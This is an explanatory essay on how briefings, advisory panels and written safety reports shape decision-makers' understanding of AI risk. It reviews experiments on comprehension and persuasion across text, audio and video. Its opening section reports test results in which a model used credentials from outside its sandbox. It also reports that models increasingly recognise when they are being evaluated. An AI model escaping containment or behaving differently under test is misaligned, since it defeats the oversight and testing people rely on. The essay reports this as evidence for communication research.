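# How spoken, interactive and written presentation affects decision-makers' understanding of AI risk

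## AI risk information and how it reaches decision-makers

AI risk information is any material about the harm an artificial intelligence system might do, how likely that harm is, and how well the precautions against it work. Most of it comes from a small number of people at the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, at the outside groups that test those models, and in academic research. Decision-makers are people with authority to act on AI risk, such as legislators, ministers, regulators and company board members, and the staff who advise them. Most work outside these groups and few could test a model themselves, so what they know depends on what others tell them and how it is presented.

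Information about AI risk reaches decision-makers through a channel, which can be speech, video, text or live exchange. Within a channel, the content can be laid out in different formats: words or numbers, long or short, story or statistics, table or chart.

### What the information consists of

Test results are the most concrete kind of AI risk information. A developer gives a model a set of tasks and counts how often something goes wrong. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain what a model does. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*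 (2026). Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, so the model's behaviour in ordinary use may be quite different.

Probability estimates can look just like test results but have a different origin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", as quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The figure expresses his degree of belief rather than a frequency measured over repeated trials, but if it appeared on a slide next to the 3.1%, nothing would mark the difference.

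Judgements about risk are usually expressed in words. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5.1, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, covers alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its makers intend. On alignment, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low". Both phrases are verbal probabilities, words used in place of a number, and Anthropic's summary gives no number for either. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. A reader who skips that explanation could easily conclude that the company had measured an increase in danger, when the assessors had mainly become less certain.

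Decision-makers also hear experts contradict each other, though sometimes the experts are answering different questions. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the New York City Council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary' in NYC hearing* (2026). Anthropic's "low" rating was for the risk from its current model, while Coxon was talking about where the whole industry is heading. Other disputes concern the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next card in the series, headed the passage on one of Anthropic's judgements about model autonomy "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

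### Why it is hard to understand

Unfamiliar terms make AI risk information harder to understand. Anthropic's card uses "CB-1" for a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" for a model that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Ordinary-looking words may cause more trouble because readers are less likely to ask about them. For instance, a test is "saturated" when models score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them.

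The data on some AI risks are also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on over 100 experts, finds solid evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks, also typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation or nuclear power, so a minister who learns that a model misbehaves in 3% of tests has no agreed figure to compare it with.

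More testing would not remove all of the doubt. Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on how the thing they study works or on what probabilities to assign. At the New York hearing, Council Speaker Julie Menin concluded from four AI companies' answers that none of them "can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening". Test results before release do not even reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Models can increasingly tell tests apart from real use. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI noted more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2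 Astra than in its predecessor.

Most of the sources have something at stake. Anthropic ran the majority of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares such arrangements to companies "checking their own homework". It also says that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, has an interest too, since he works at AVERI, an institute that, according to AP, supports compulsory audits of frontier developers. His position is a reason to check the claim about missing detail, which readers can do by looking at a system card.

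Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is accurate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of publishing results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic's card states which version each test used, so a careful reader can allow for this. More complete documentation does not prove that the testing was rigorous, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for presenting evaluation records in a common layout, warns that developers may present it as if it did.

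Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test, evaluate and monitor emerging risks, and about how well different precautions work. Access alone would not be enough, because most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to the UN panel findings summarised in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

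### Three routes

Three routes carry most of this material to the people who must act on it.

| Route | Who speaks | Can the receiver ask questions? | Who sets the pace? | What record remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | One or a few experts, officials or company staff, live | Yes, on the spot | The speaker, until someone interrupts | Often only slides and private notes |
| Advisory panel | A group of appointed experts, usually through a chair or a joint text | Yes, at meetings or by commissioning work | The panel and its calendar | Minutes or a joint report, with or without dissents |
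| Written safety report | A developer or expert group, through a document | No, short of writing to the authors | The reader | The full text |

Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders had scheduled a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026 with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 scientists from 37 countries, is probably the advisory panel with the widest membership. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. OpenAI published a written safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

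When decision-makers can ask questions, they and the expert can go back and forth until both know that a point has been understood, a process called grounding. If a senator misunderstands a statistic and asks, "So three in every hundred users?", the expert can correct the mistake immediately. Whoever writes a system card never learns that a reader made the same mistake. But readers can stop, go back a page and look up a term, which listeners cannot do without holding up the meeting.

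In practice, the same information can travel by several routes. The UN panel produced a document, which its co-chair Maria Ressa then reduced to three spoken points for reporters, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). An adviser may read a system card and summarise it for a minister in two minutes in a corridor. The spoken summary leaves out most of the detail, and the minister's understanding can be no better than the adviser's unless somebody goes back to the text.

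### An invented example: 6 runs in 200

In an invented case, a developer gives a new model 200 test runs, each with an opportunity to do something its instructions forbid. The model misbehaves in 6 of them, or 3%. The developer reports a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%.

The interval is needed because 200 runs are only a sample of all the runs the developer might have tried. The textbook shortcut extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 3%. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or about 1.2 percentage points, which gives an interval of 0.6% to 5.4%. This shortcut is inaccurate when the count is as small as 6. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 1.4% to 6.4%, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 1.1% to 6.4%. "Roughly 1% to 6%" is therefore a fair summary. The "95%" means that if the developer repeated the whole exercise many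 times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate for those test conditions.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the 200 runs were 20 tasks repeated ten times each, and one task produced all six failures, the correct interval would be wider.

A decision-maker who has understood the result should be able to say four things about it:

1. The developer counted forbidden actions in test runs and found 6 in 200. The 3% is a share of runs. It is not a share of users, and it is certainly not the probability of a disaster.
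2. The true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 6%, so a rival model with 10 failures in 200 is not clearly worse.
3. Small rates add up. At 3%, a thousand similar runs would produce about 30 failures, and even a hundred would produce at least one with a probability of about 95%.
4. The test cannot show how often the model will misbehave in real use, how much harm a failure would do, or whether the model behaved better because it recognised a test. The interval covers none of this, since it deals only with the luck of the sample.

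I would expect the last of these to be the easiest to lose in a summary.

A result with no failures needs the same caution. If the model had misbehaved in none of the 200 runs, a true rate of up to about 1.5% would still fit the data. Bengio and colleagues make this point more generally about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. They write that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low, especially when the testers had limited access or resources.

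### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a legislator hears about the 6 runs in a briefing, says it was very clear, and votes for a testing law the next week. Neither the comment nor the vote shows that the legislator understood the result, so they aren't enough to call the briefing a success.

Comprehension means being able to state what was presented, apply it and draw correct inferences from it. Researchers test it with questions that have right answers, and the four statements above would be fairly easy to turn into such questions. The choice of question matters because someone can pick "3%" from a list by memory alone, but needs some grasp of what the number means to work out what to expect from a thousand runs.

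Felt understanding is how well a person believes they have understood something. Researchers usually measure it with a self-rating, say from 1 to 7, which becomes informative when they compare it with the same person's test score. Feedback forms about whether a session was clear or useful measure something close to felt understanding, and they cannot replace a test.

Persuasion is a change in attitude or position, whether or not comprehension improved. Researchers measure it by asking about support for a policy before and after a message, or by comparing randomly assigned groups that did and did not receive the message. Our legislator might have backed the law after mistaking 3% for the chance of catastrophe, which would count as strong persuasion and poor comprehension. Someone could also understand the result perfectly and see no reason to change their vote.

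Reliance on the source is the extent to which a person's judgement depends on who is speaking instead of what they say. People who rely on the source use cues such as the speaker's rank, affiliation, likeability or confidence to judge a claim without examining its content. Psychologists distinguish heuristic processing, or judging a message by simple rules such as "experts are usually right", from systematic processing, or working through its arguments and evidence. To test which one people are using, an experimenter can attribute the same account of the 6 runs to a professor for half the participants and to a company spokesperson for the rest. Independently, half of each group gets a version with a plain error in it. If ratings differ between speakers but not between the versions with and without the error, people are relying on the source.

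Relying on such cues is often reasonable, because a minister cannot rerun the 200 tests and has to trust somebody. It becomes a problem when the cue has little to do with accuracy, as when a minister trusts a confident speaker over one with a better record.

### What evidence exists

The available record on how AI risk is presented to decision-makers consists mostly of system cards, panel reports, testimony and news coverage. These show what experts presented and sometimes how officials reacted, but they contain little about what anyone understood. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, writes in its foreword that the 2026 edition added scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers grasp the range of possible outcomes. A comprehension test would be needed to show whether the additions had that effect.

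Few experiments have given real decision-makers AI risk information by different routes and then tested their comprehension. Most conclusions about briefings, panels and safety reports therefore rely on evidence about other people, other subjects or both. Persuasion research compares channels and source cues, and risk communication research compares ways of expressing probability, but both mostly study students or members of the public. Field trials have tested serving officials, but on subjects other than AI.

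## Comprehension when reading and when listening

Readers can slow down, reread and search, while listeners hear speech once, at the speaker's pace. Text should therefore suit difficult material better than speech, and several experiments support this. However, the average difference in comprehension is small, and it depends on who sets the pace and what kind of question the researchers ask afterwards.

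### How the channel affects comprehension

Working memory holds the small amount of information that people are using at a given moment. Someone who hears the invented result of 6 failures in 200 runs has to convert it to 3%, remember that figure and work out how the interval relates to it. By then the speaker may have started explaining what a sandbox is. The listener may miss the start of that explanation while still thinking about the interval, or give up on the interval to keep up. A reader can stop for ten seconds to work out the interval before reading on.

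Missing one sentence can lead people to misunderstand later ones. *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?* (Clinton-Lisell, 2023) describes comprehension as taking in the words, connecting the ideas in them and joining those ideas to what one already knows. A listener who missed that the 200 runs were tests may take everything that follows as a description of ordinary use.

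Speech has advantages too. A speaker's tone and pauses show which words belong together, and listeners can't skip the parts that seem tedious, as readers can. In a safety report, those parts may well include the paragraph on test conditions.

### Chaiken and Eagly's experiment

The psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly published a much-cited comparison of text, audio and video in 1976. Chaiken's 1975 master's thesis under Eagly, *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, describes the design and results in detail.

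The analysis covered 252 psychology undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts, who believed they were helping to evaluate a law school's training programme. They read a background sheet about a company that had failed to pay its unionised workers a Christmas bonus. Then each student received a law student's case for the company, which made three arguments in about 955 words. Some read a transcript, some heard an audio recording and some watched a video. Both recordings lasted about seven minutes, and readers had seven minutes with the transcript.

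Half the students in each channel got an easy version and half a difficult one. The two versions had essentially the same content, but the difficult one used rarer words ("wage accretion" instead of "wage increase") and its sentences averaged about 30 words instead of 20. For the recordings, an amateur actor delivered each version once confidently and once hesitantly.

Chaiken measured comprehension by asking students to summarise the arguments they remembered, answer five multiple-choice questions and answer six short questions in their own words. Students also rated how difficult the message was to understand, and marked on a 15-point scale whether the company should have to compensate the workers. Chaiken calculated opinion change by comparing their answers on this scale with the average of 47 other students who had seen only the background sheet.

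| Average result | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments recalled | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.92 |
| Multiple-choice answers correct, out of 5 | 3.32 | 2.93 | 2.94 |
| Short answers correct, out of 6 | 4.39 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Opinion change, easy version | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Opinion change, difficult version | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

Readers scored higher than the audio and video groups on all three tests, by about half a question out of six on the short answers. Their lead over both groups was statistically significant for arguments recalled and for short answers. The audio and video groups had nearly the same scores.

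The textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) gives the usual summary of the experiment, which is that students understood the easy message equally well in every channel and the difficult one best in writing. The averages follow that pattern, but when Chaiken tested whether the gap between channels depended on difficulty, the result was not significant for any of the three comprehension tests. The short answers came closest, with a p-value of .13, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would turn up about 13% of the time by chance alone. The result was significant for the students' own ratings of difficulty, but those ratings are closer to a measure of how well students felt they understood. The experiment is therefore good evidence that readers understood more overall, but only suggestive evidence that difficulty was the reason.

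Two older experiments that Chaiken reviews make it more plausible that the advantage of reading depends on difficulty. Harwood (1951) used passages ranging from very easy to very difficult, and readers did significantly better than listeners only on the harder ones. Beighley (1952) found that readers did better on both an easy and a hard speech, but by more on the hard one. Skilled speakers helped Beighley's listeners with the hard speech, but not enough to match the readers.

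The time limit probably helped Chaiken's readers. They had seven minutes to read 955 words, or about 136 words a minute. Most adults read silently much faster than that, so many of the students would have had time to finish and reread, unlike an adviser with three minutes before a meeting.

Opinion change followed a different pattern from test scores. With the easy version, video changed opinions most and text least, although comprehension was about the same in all three channels. With the difficult version, text changed opinions most. This reversal was highly significant. Students' combined test scores correlated only .33 with opinion change, accounting for about 11% of the variation in opinion change. How pleasant students had found the experience was a slightly better predictor. Judging the easy versions by their effect on opinion would therefore have wrongly suggested that video viewers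 understood most. Video's effect on opinion may come partly from the speaker, since Chaiken and Eagly found in a 1983 experiment that video made likeable speakers more persuasive and unlikeable ones less so.

### When the advantage of text disappears

Clinton-Lisell (2021) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It covers 46 studies that compared reading with listening, with 4,687 participants across several age groups. It measures the difference in Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. A positive value means comprehension was better when reading.

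| Studies or questions included | g | p |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | .23 |
| Readers set their own pace | 0.13 | .049 |
| Experimenter set the readers' pace | −0.32 | .16 |
| Literal questions | −0.01 | .93 |
| General comprehension questions | 0.15 | .05 |
| Questions requiring inference | 0.36 | .02 |

The overall difference (g = 0.07) is close to zero. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader does better than about 53% of listeners, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Readers did reliably better only when they could set their own pace, and that advantage was small and only just significant. When experimenters controlled the pace of both reading and listening, the estimate favoured listening, but it was too imprecise to show that listening is better.

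Clinton-Lisell pointed out in her 2023 paper that none of the studies in the earlier review let listeners set the pace. The studies compared readers, who could stop and go back, with listeners, who could not, so they cannot show whether someone with a pause button would understand a recording as well as a reader understands the page.

The difference between reading and listening also depended on the type of question. Listeners did as well as readers on literal questions, but readers did better on inference (g = 0.36), with the average reader outscoring about 64% of listeners. The inference result is probably the most useful one in the review for AI risk. Repeating that a model misbehaved in 3% of runs is a literal task, but working out what that rate would mean over a thousand runs, or whether a rival model with a slightly higher count is really worse, requires inference. A minister who only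 heard the result might quote it as accurately as one who read it and still be less able to use it.

Few of these experiments involved people who read for a living. *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems* (Kasper and Morris, 1988) came a little closer, with 24 business faculty and graduate students who each received messages by electronic mail, audio and audio with video. They understood more when they read than when they listened. They did not rate the messages as harder in one channel than another, so they may have missed things while listening without noticing. However, a modest difference in the ratings would have been hard to detect with only 24 people.

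People can remember less from video than from audio. Corston and Colman (1997), in *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, gave 108 students the same health warning as a printed transcript, an audiotape or a video of someone speaking to the camera. Students recalled it equally well from print and audio, and significantly less well from video. Self-pacing cannot explain why video did worse than audio, because both ran at a fixed speed. A more likely explanation is that the speaker's face distracted the students. In Chaiken's study, viewers and listeners both reported more distraction than readers, but viewers scored almost the same as listeners on the test, so a visible speaker does not always make a message harder to remember.

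Pictures that illustrate the words are a separate case. In *What Remains in Mind?*, Schneiders (2020) tested 381 internet users in Germany on the environmental effects of eating meat. Each participant received either an animated video of 5 minutes 24 seconds, its soundtrack, an 827-word transcript or a web page that mixed text with short clips. They could spend as long as they liked and did not know that a test would follow. The test had ten questions, seven of them multiple choice.

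Video viewers scored 66% on average, users of the mixed page 65%, readers 61% and listeners 59%. Scores were significantly higher for video and the mixed page than for audio, but text did not differ significantly from video or audio. Video viewers outscored listeners by about a third of a standard deviation. Some of video's lead may reflect the choice of questions, because Schneiders asked none about information that the original video had conveyed in words alone.

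Readers in this experiment also spent the least time, averaging 275 seconds compared with 335 for video, and learned the most per minute. The shorter time seems to have lowered their scores somewhat. Control over the pace helps people who use it to reread, but it also lets them hurry. Listeners made little use of this control. They spent an average of 312 seconds on a 324-second recording, so most of them probably played it no more than once.

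Schneiders also describes an experiment by Walma van der Molen and van der Voort (2000) that helps explain when video works. Adults remembered more from children's television news than from a printed version of the same stories, but they remembered more from print when the news was made for adults. The researchers attributed this to the pictures, which show what the words describe in children's news, whereas adult news relies on stock footage and people talking. An animation of 200 test runs in which six turn red would resemble the children's news, while a video of an executive reading out the same result would resemble the adult news.

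Education may also matter. Grabe, Kamhawi and Yegiyan (2009), as Stiff and Mongeau report, found that people with no more than a high-school education recalled more news from television than from newspapers or the internet, while people with advanced degrees recalled more from the written versions. Since many ministers, board members and advisers have degrees, this is some reason to expect text to suit them. But the experiment measured recall of ordinary news, and someone with a doctorate in law may still find a table of model evaluations hard to read.

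### Fluent speakers and felt understanding

A good speaker can make listeners feel well informed even if they have not learned more. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, by Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, describes a 2013 experiment in which students watched a one-minute science lecture. In one version the lecturer stood upright and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled through the same script. Students rated the smooth version 4.2 out of 5 on average and the halting one 1.5, but they remembered about the same amount from each. Those who saw the smooth version had predicted that they would remember about twice as much as they did.

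A halting lecture longer than one minute might bore people into learning less, so Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory. The theory deals with telling real signals from noise and uses terms such as "miss" and "false alarm" that also appear in reports of AI tests. This time the students heard the lecturer but saw only slides and animations. In the first of three experiments, they again rated the fluent lecturer much higher, by 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations depending on the question. They scored 66% on a multiple-choice test after the fluent version and 65% after the halting one.

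Students' sense of how well they understood did not rise in that experiment. Both groups predicted a score of 62% and gave similar ratings of how well they had learned the material. But in the third experiment, where students took the test a day later, those who based their predictions on the lecturer were more likely to be overconfident after a fluent delivery. The slides may have given the other students a better basis for their predictions.

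Witherby and Carpenter, in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning*, used the same recordings with students who watched on their own computers. Students who heard the fluent version rated their learning higher, by 0.52 standard deviations in the first experiment (112 students) and 0.41 in the second (214 students). The scores they predicted for themselves did not differ reliably from the other group's in either experiment. A fluent speaker's effect on felt understanding therefore seems to depend partly on how researchers ask about it. A general question such as "How well did you learn this?" is closer than a score prediction to what organisers put on a feedback form.

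Students in the first online experiment scored 61% on the test after the fluent version and 54% after the halting one. The difference was not significant, but with only 112 students, the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage for the fluent version to a benefit of about 0.6 standard deviations. In the second experiment, which had nearly twice as many students, there was almost no difference (0.04 standard deviations).

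Most other replications also found that fluent lecturing raises students' felt understanding but not their test scores. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found no difference in scores between fluent and less fluent lecturers, whether they tested students immediately or the next day. The two experiments in *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) had the same result, and telling students beforehand that the lecturer was experienced made no significant difference. However, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found an effect on test performance as well.

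Poor delivery could surely reduce comprehension, for example if a speaker mumbles or loses the thread for an hour. But the experiments show that a large improvement in how an audience rates a speaker can come with little or no improvement in what it learns. If board members call one briefing on a model's risks much clearer than another, they may be responding only to the speaker's delivery and may not have learned more.

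### Speech and text together

People can also read and listen at once, but psychologists disagree about whether this helps. According to one theory, working memory has separate channels for what people see and what they hear, so using both should let them take in more. Others argue that presenting the same words in both channels adds no information and still takes effort to process. People usually read faster than the voice speaks, so they have to ignore it or wait for it. Psychologists call the resulting loss of comprehension the redundancy effect.

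Clinton-Lisell combined 30 studies, with 1,945 participants, that compared reading a text while hearing all of it with reading alone. Adding audio improved comprehension slightly overall (g = 0.18). The benefit came from studies in which the experimenter controlled the pace of reading (g = 0.41). When readers set their own pace, audio made little difference (g = 0.06, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.19). She excluded studies of people with learning disabilities, who an earlier review had found did benefit.

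Some studies in the review found large losses, despite the average. Holmes (1985) found that people who read and listened at the same time scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on inference questions than people who only read. Holmes and Allison (1986) found a similar loss of 0.57. Other studies found equally large gains, including on tests of vocabulary and overall comprehension. Redundancy may therefore harm comprehension in some cases, but not as a general rule, and the harm may be greatest on inference questions.

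Reading a document aloud is unlikely to add much for an official who already has it and has time to read it. It may help when the official can't control the pace, for example when a presenter shows a paragraph on the screen for twenty seconds. All these studies presented the complete text in both speech and writing, so they provide little evidence about slides that carry only a few key words. They also did not test giving people the document the day before and discussing it afterwards, which would avoid any interference between listening and reading.

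### Presenting a technical AI risk message

The case for putting technical AI risk information in writing is reasonably good, because the material is difficult, most of its readers are well educated, and decisions depend more on inference than on recall. Someone presenting the 6-in-200 result should give people a page with the count, the interval and the test conditions, and enough time to read it twice. If a recording is the only option, it should at least come with a transcript.

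It is much less certain how well this would work with decision-makers. Most of the participants were students, and they read or heard a single short message about a bonus, a health risk or a scientific idea. Chaiken made her message difficult with long sentences and rare words, whereas AI risk information is difficult partly because the evidence is thin and the probabilities are unfamiliar. Rereading a verbal probability such as "low" may not help a reader learn what number the author meant.

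The experiments also ensured that everyone received the message, whereas a minister may never open the document and would then learn more from a mediocre briefing. Recordings are also a poor model for a live briefing, because the audience can't interrupt to ask what a term means.

A direct test would need about 120 participants in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, the figure for inference questions. For the difference of 0.13 found with self-paced reading, it would need about 930 in each. Either sample would be larger than the United States Senate, which has 100 members. Giving each person some results in writing and others in speech would considerably reduce the number of participants needed, and including staff advisers would make the required number easier to recruit.

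## Reliance on the source when the speaker is visible

In Chaiken and Eagly's 1976 experiment, video was the most persuasive format when the message was easy, possibly because viewers could see the law student who was speaking. Viewers can judge a speaker's face and manner as well as the argument, and judging a person takes much less effort than checking a claim about sandbox tests.

### Two models of persuasion

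*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message* (Chaiken, 1980) set out the ideas behind the heuristic-systematic model. People want their opinions to be correct, but they also want to save effort. Systematic processing takes more work. Heuristic processing is quicker but less reliable, since people may accept a bad conclusion from a speaker they like or reject a good one from a speaker they don't. Chaiken expected people to do the extra work when a mistake would matter, either because the issue affects them or because they will have to defend their opinion.

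To examine arguments, people need both the motivation and the ability. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) lists time pressure, distraction and the communication channel among the things that can limit that ability. A minister who cares a great deal about AI risk but has four minutes before a vote may still judge a briefing only by who wrote it.

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed at about the same time, makes similar predictions. Elaboration means thinking through a message's arguments using what one already knows. People who are motivated and able to do this take the "central route", and their opinions depend mainly on how good the arguments are. Everyone else takes the "peripheral route" and relies on cues such as the speaker's expertise.

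The models differ mainly over how the two kinds of processing combine. In the heuristic-systematic model, they can happen together and add to each other. A minister might follow a professor's explanation of the 6 failures in 200 runs, find it convincing, and then trust it more because it came from a professor. In the elaboration likelihood model, simple cues lose influence as people think harder. The model also allows one feature of the source to have different effects. A minister who is barely listening might accept the explanation because of the professor's title, without thinking it through, while a half-interested one might decide because of the title that the explanation is worth following.

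### How well the key experiments hold up

In Chaiken's first experiment, 183 students at the University of Massachusetts each read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates. The administrator then gave two or six arguments for either sleeping much less than eight hours a night or moving to a three-term academic year. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one.

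Students who did not expect to discuss the topic moved 2.59 points towards the likeable administrator's position on a 15-point scale, but only 1.18 towards the unlikeable one's. The number of arguments made no significant difference to how far they moved. Students who expected a discussion changed their opinions significantly more after six arguments than after two, while likeability made no significant difference (2.48 points for the likeable administrator and 1.88 for the unlikeable one). They also spent longer reading and recalled more of the arguments.

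These results are weak evidence that involvement switched students from one kind of processing to the other. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing, and when Chaiken tested the difference between the groups directly, the p-values were .25 for likeability and .24 for the number of arguments. Perceived expertise also correlated with opinion change about as strongly among students who expected a discussion (.25) as among those who did not (.29). Caring about a topic may therefore reduce the influence of a pleasant manner without reducing that of apparent expertise, which is the more important cue in an AI briefing.

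The second experiment gave clearer support. Chaiken asked 80 students at the University of Toronto to read either one argument for the three-term year from a likeable speaker or five from an unlikeable one. When the reform would not start until 1985, the likeable speaker's single argument moved opinions by 4.68 points and the unlikeable speaker's five moved them by 2.18. When it could start in 1981, the five arguments moved them slightly more than the one (3.73 points against 2.78). The 1981 difference was not significant by itself, but the change in pattern between the two start dates was.

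Opinions based on liking the source may also fade faster. When an experimenter telephoned the students from the first experiment about ten days later, the likeable administrator's effect had fallen from 2.59 to 1.65 points among those who had not expected a discussion. Opinions stayed roughly steady among those who had expected one. A legislator won over by a charming briefer might likewise drift back toward their earlier view before the vote.

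Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, one of the founding studies of the elaboration likelihood model. They showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments influenced students more when they were highly involved with the product, and the endorser influenced them more when they were not.

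Later attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, tested the prediction that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of an argument. The 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, according to *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, but the predicted difference between people did not reliably appear. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017), Luttrell, Petty and Xu reported finding that difference with a revised procedure. In advertising, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues questioned the model's relevance after their own replication analysis, in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*

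It seems safe to conclude that good arguments persuade more than bad ones. What makes people pay attention to the difference is less certain and may depend on small details of the experiment. The Many Labs test also concerned arguments rather than speakers, so it doesn't show how much people rely on source cues.

### Liked and disliked speakers

If seeing a speaker gives people more cues about the source, it should help some speakers and hurt others. Stiff and Mongeau report that Worchel, Andreoli and Eason found this in 1975. Live and video presentations drew more attention to the speaker than writing did, which made trusted speakers more persuasive and distrusted ones less so.

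In a 1978 follow-up, Andreoli and Worchel presented a message on television, on radio or in writing and attributed it to a newscaster, a serving representative, a former representative or a political candidate. Participants trusted the newscaster and the former representative most and the candidate least. Television was the most effective medium for the two most trusted sources and the least effective for the candidate, and no medium had an advantage overall. A candidate may know as much about a subject as a former representative but is also seeking votes.

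In Chaiken and Eagly's 1983 experiment, as Skalski and Tamborini describe it, students received a speech by a likeable or an unlikeable speaker in print, on audiotape or on videotape. The likeable speaker was more persuasive on audio and video than in print, and the unlikeable one was more persuasive in print. Stiff and Mongeau group audio with writing for unlikeable speakers, but Choriki (1984), in *Source versus message cues in persuasion*, quotes Chaiken and Eagly grouping it with video. If that is right, a voice may be enough to produce the effect, in which case turning off the camera in an online briefing would not remove it.

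Chaiken and Eagly attributed their results to audio and video making the speaker more noticeable, but they did not measure this directly. Skalski and Tamborini did, using 152 students in a close adaptation of the experiment. After an interview that made the speaker seem likeable or unlikeable, the students either read his speech or watched it on a 10-, 20- or 50-inch screen. As expected, they generally paid more attention to him on video. But when the interview had made him seem likeable, students who paid more attention to him had more negative thoughts about him and fewer positive thoughts about his proposal. On a 15-point scale of how pleasing he was, students gave him 9.85 in print and 7.47 on the largest screen.

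These details are tentative because each condition had only 19 students and the researchers revised their statistical model after seeing how the measures behaved. They still suggest that people may like an expert's reputation more than the expert's appearance on screen, which would be a practical problem for the advice to put well-liked experts on video.

The same experiment gave some evidence that the two kinds of processing mix. Students who felt that the likeable speaker was in the room with them had more positive thoughts about his arguments. Those who felt the same about the unlikeable speaker had fewer, although the arguments were identical. A decision-maker who sincerely reports judging a briefing on its arguments may therefore have judged those arguments partly by who was speaking.

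### When visibility works differently

Seeing a credible speaker can also make people think harder. Booth-Butterfield and Gutowski (1993) gave 243 college students strong or weak arguments from a source with high or low credibility. Students responded to the quality of the arguments in print, but on audio and video the effect of argument quality depended on the source's credibility. Credibility sometimes worked as a shortcut and sometimes led students to process the arguments more thoroughly, as the elaboration likelihood model allows. Stiff and Mongeau list these findings among the more complicated ones.

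The mode of presentation also affects which characteristics of the source have more influence. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, female college students received a mobile phone advertisement on audiotape or in writing. The source's likeability had more influence on audiotape, and the source's expertise had more influence in writing. Replacing a talk with a document might therefore make the speaker's likeability matter less and their expertise matter more.

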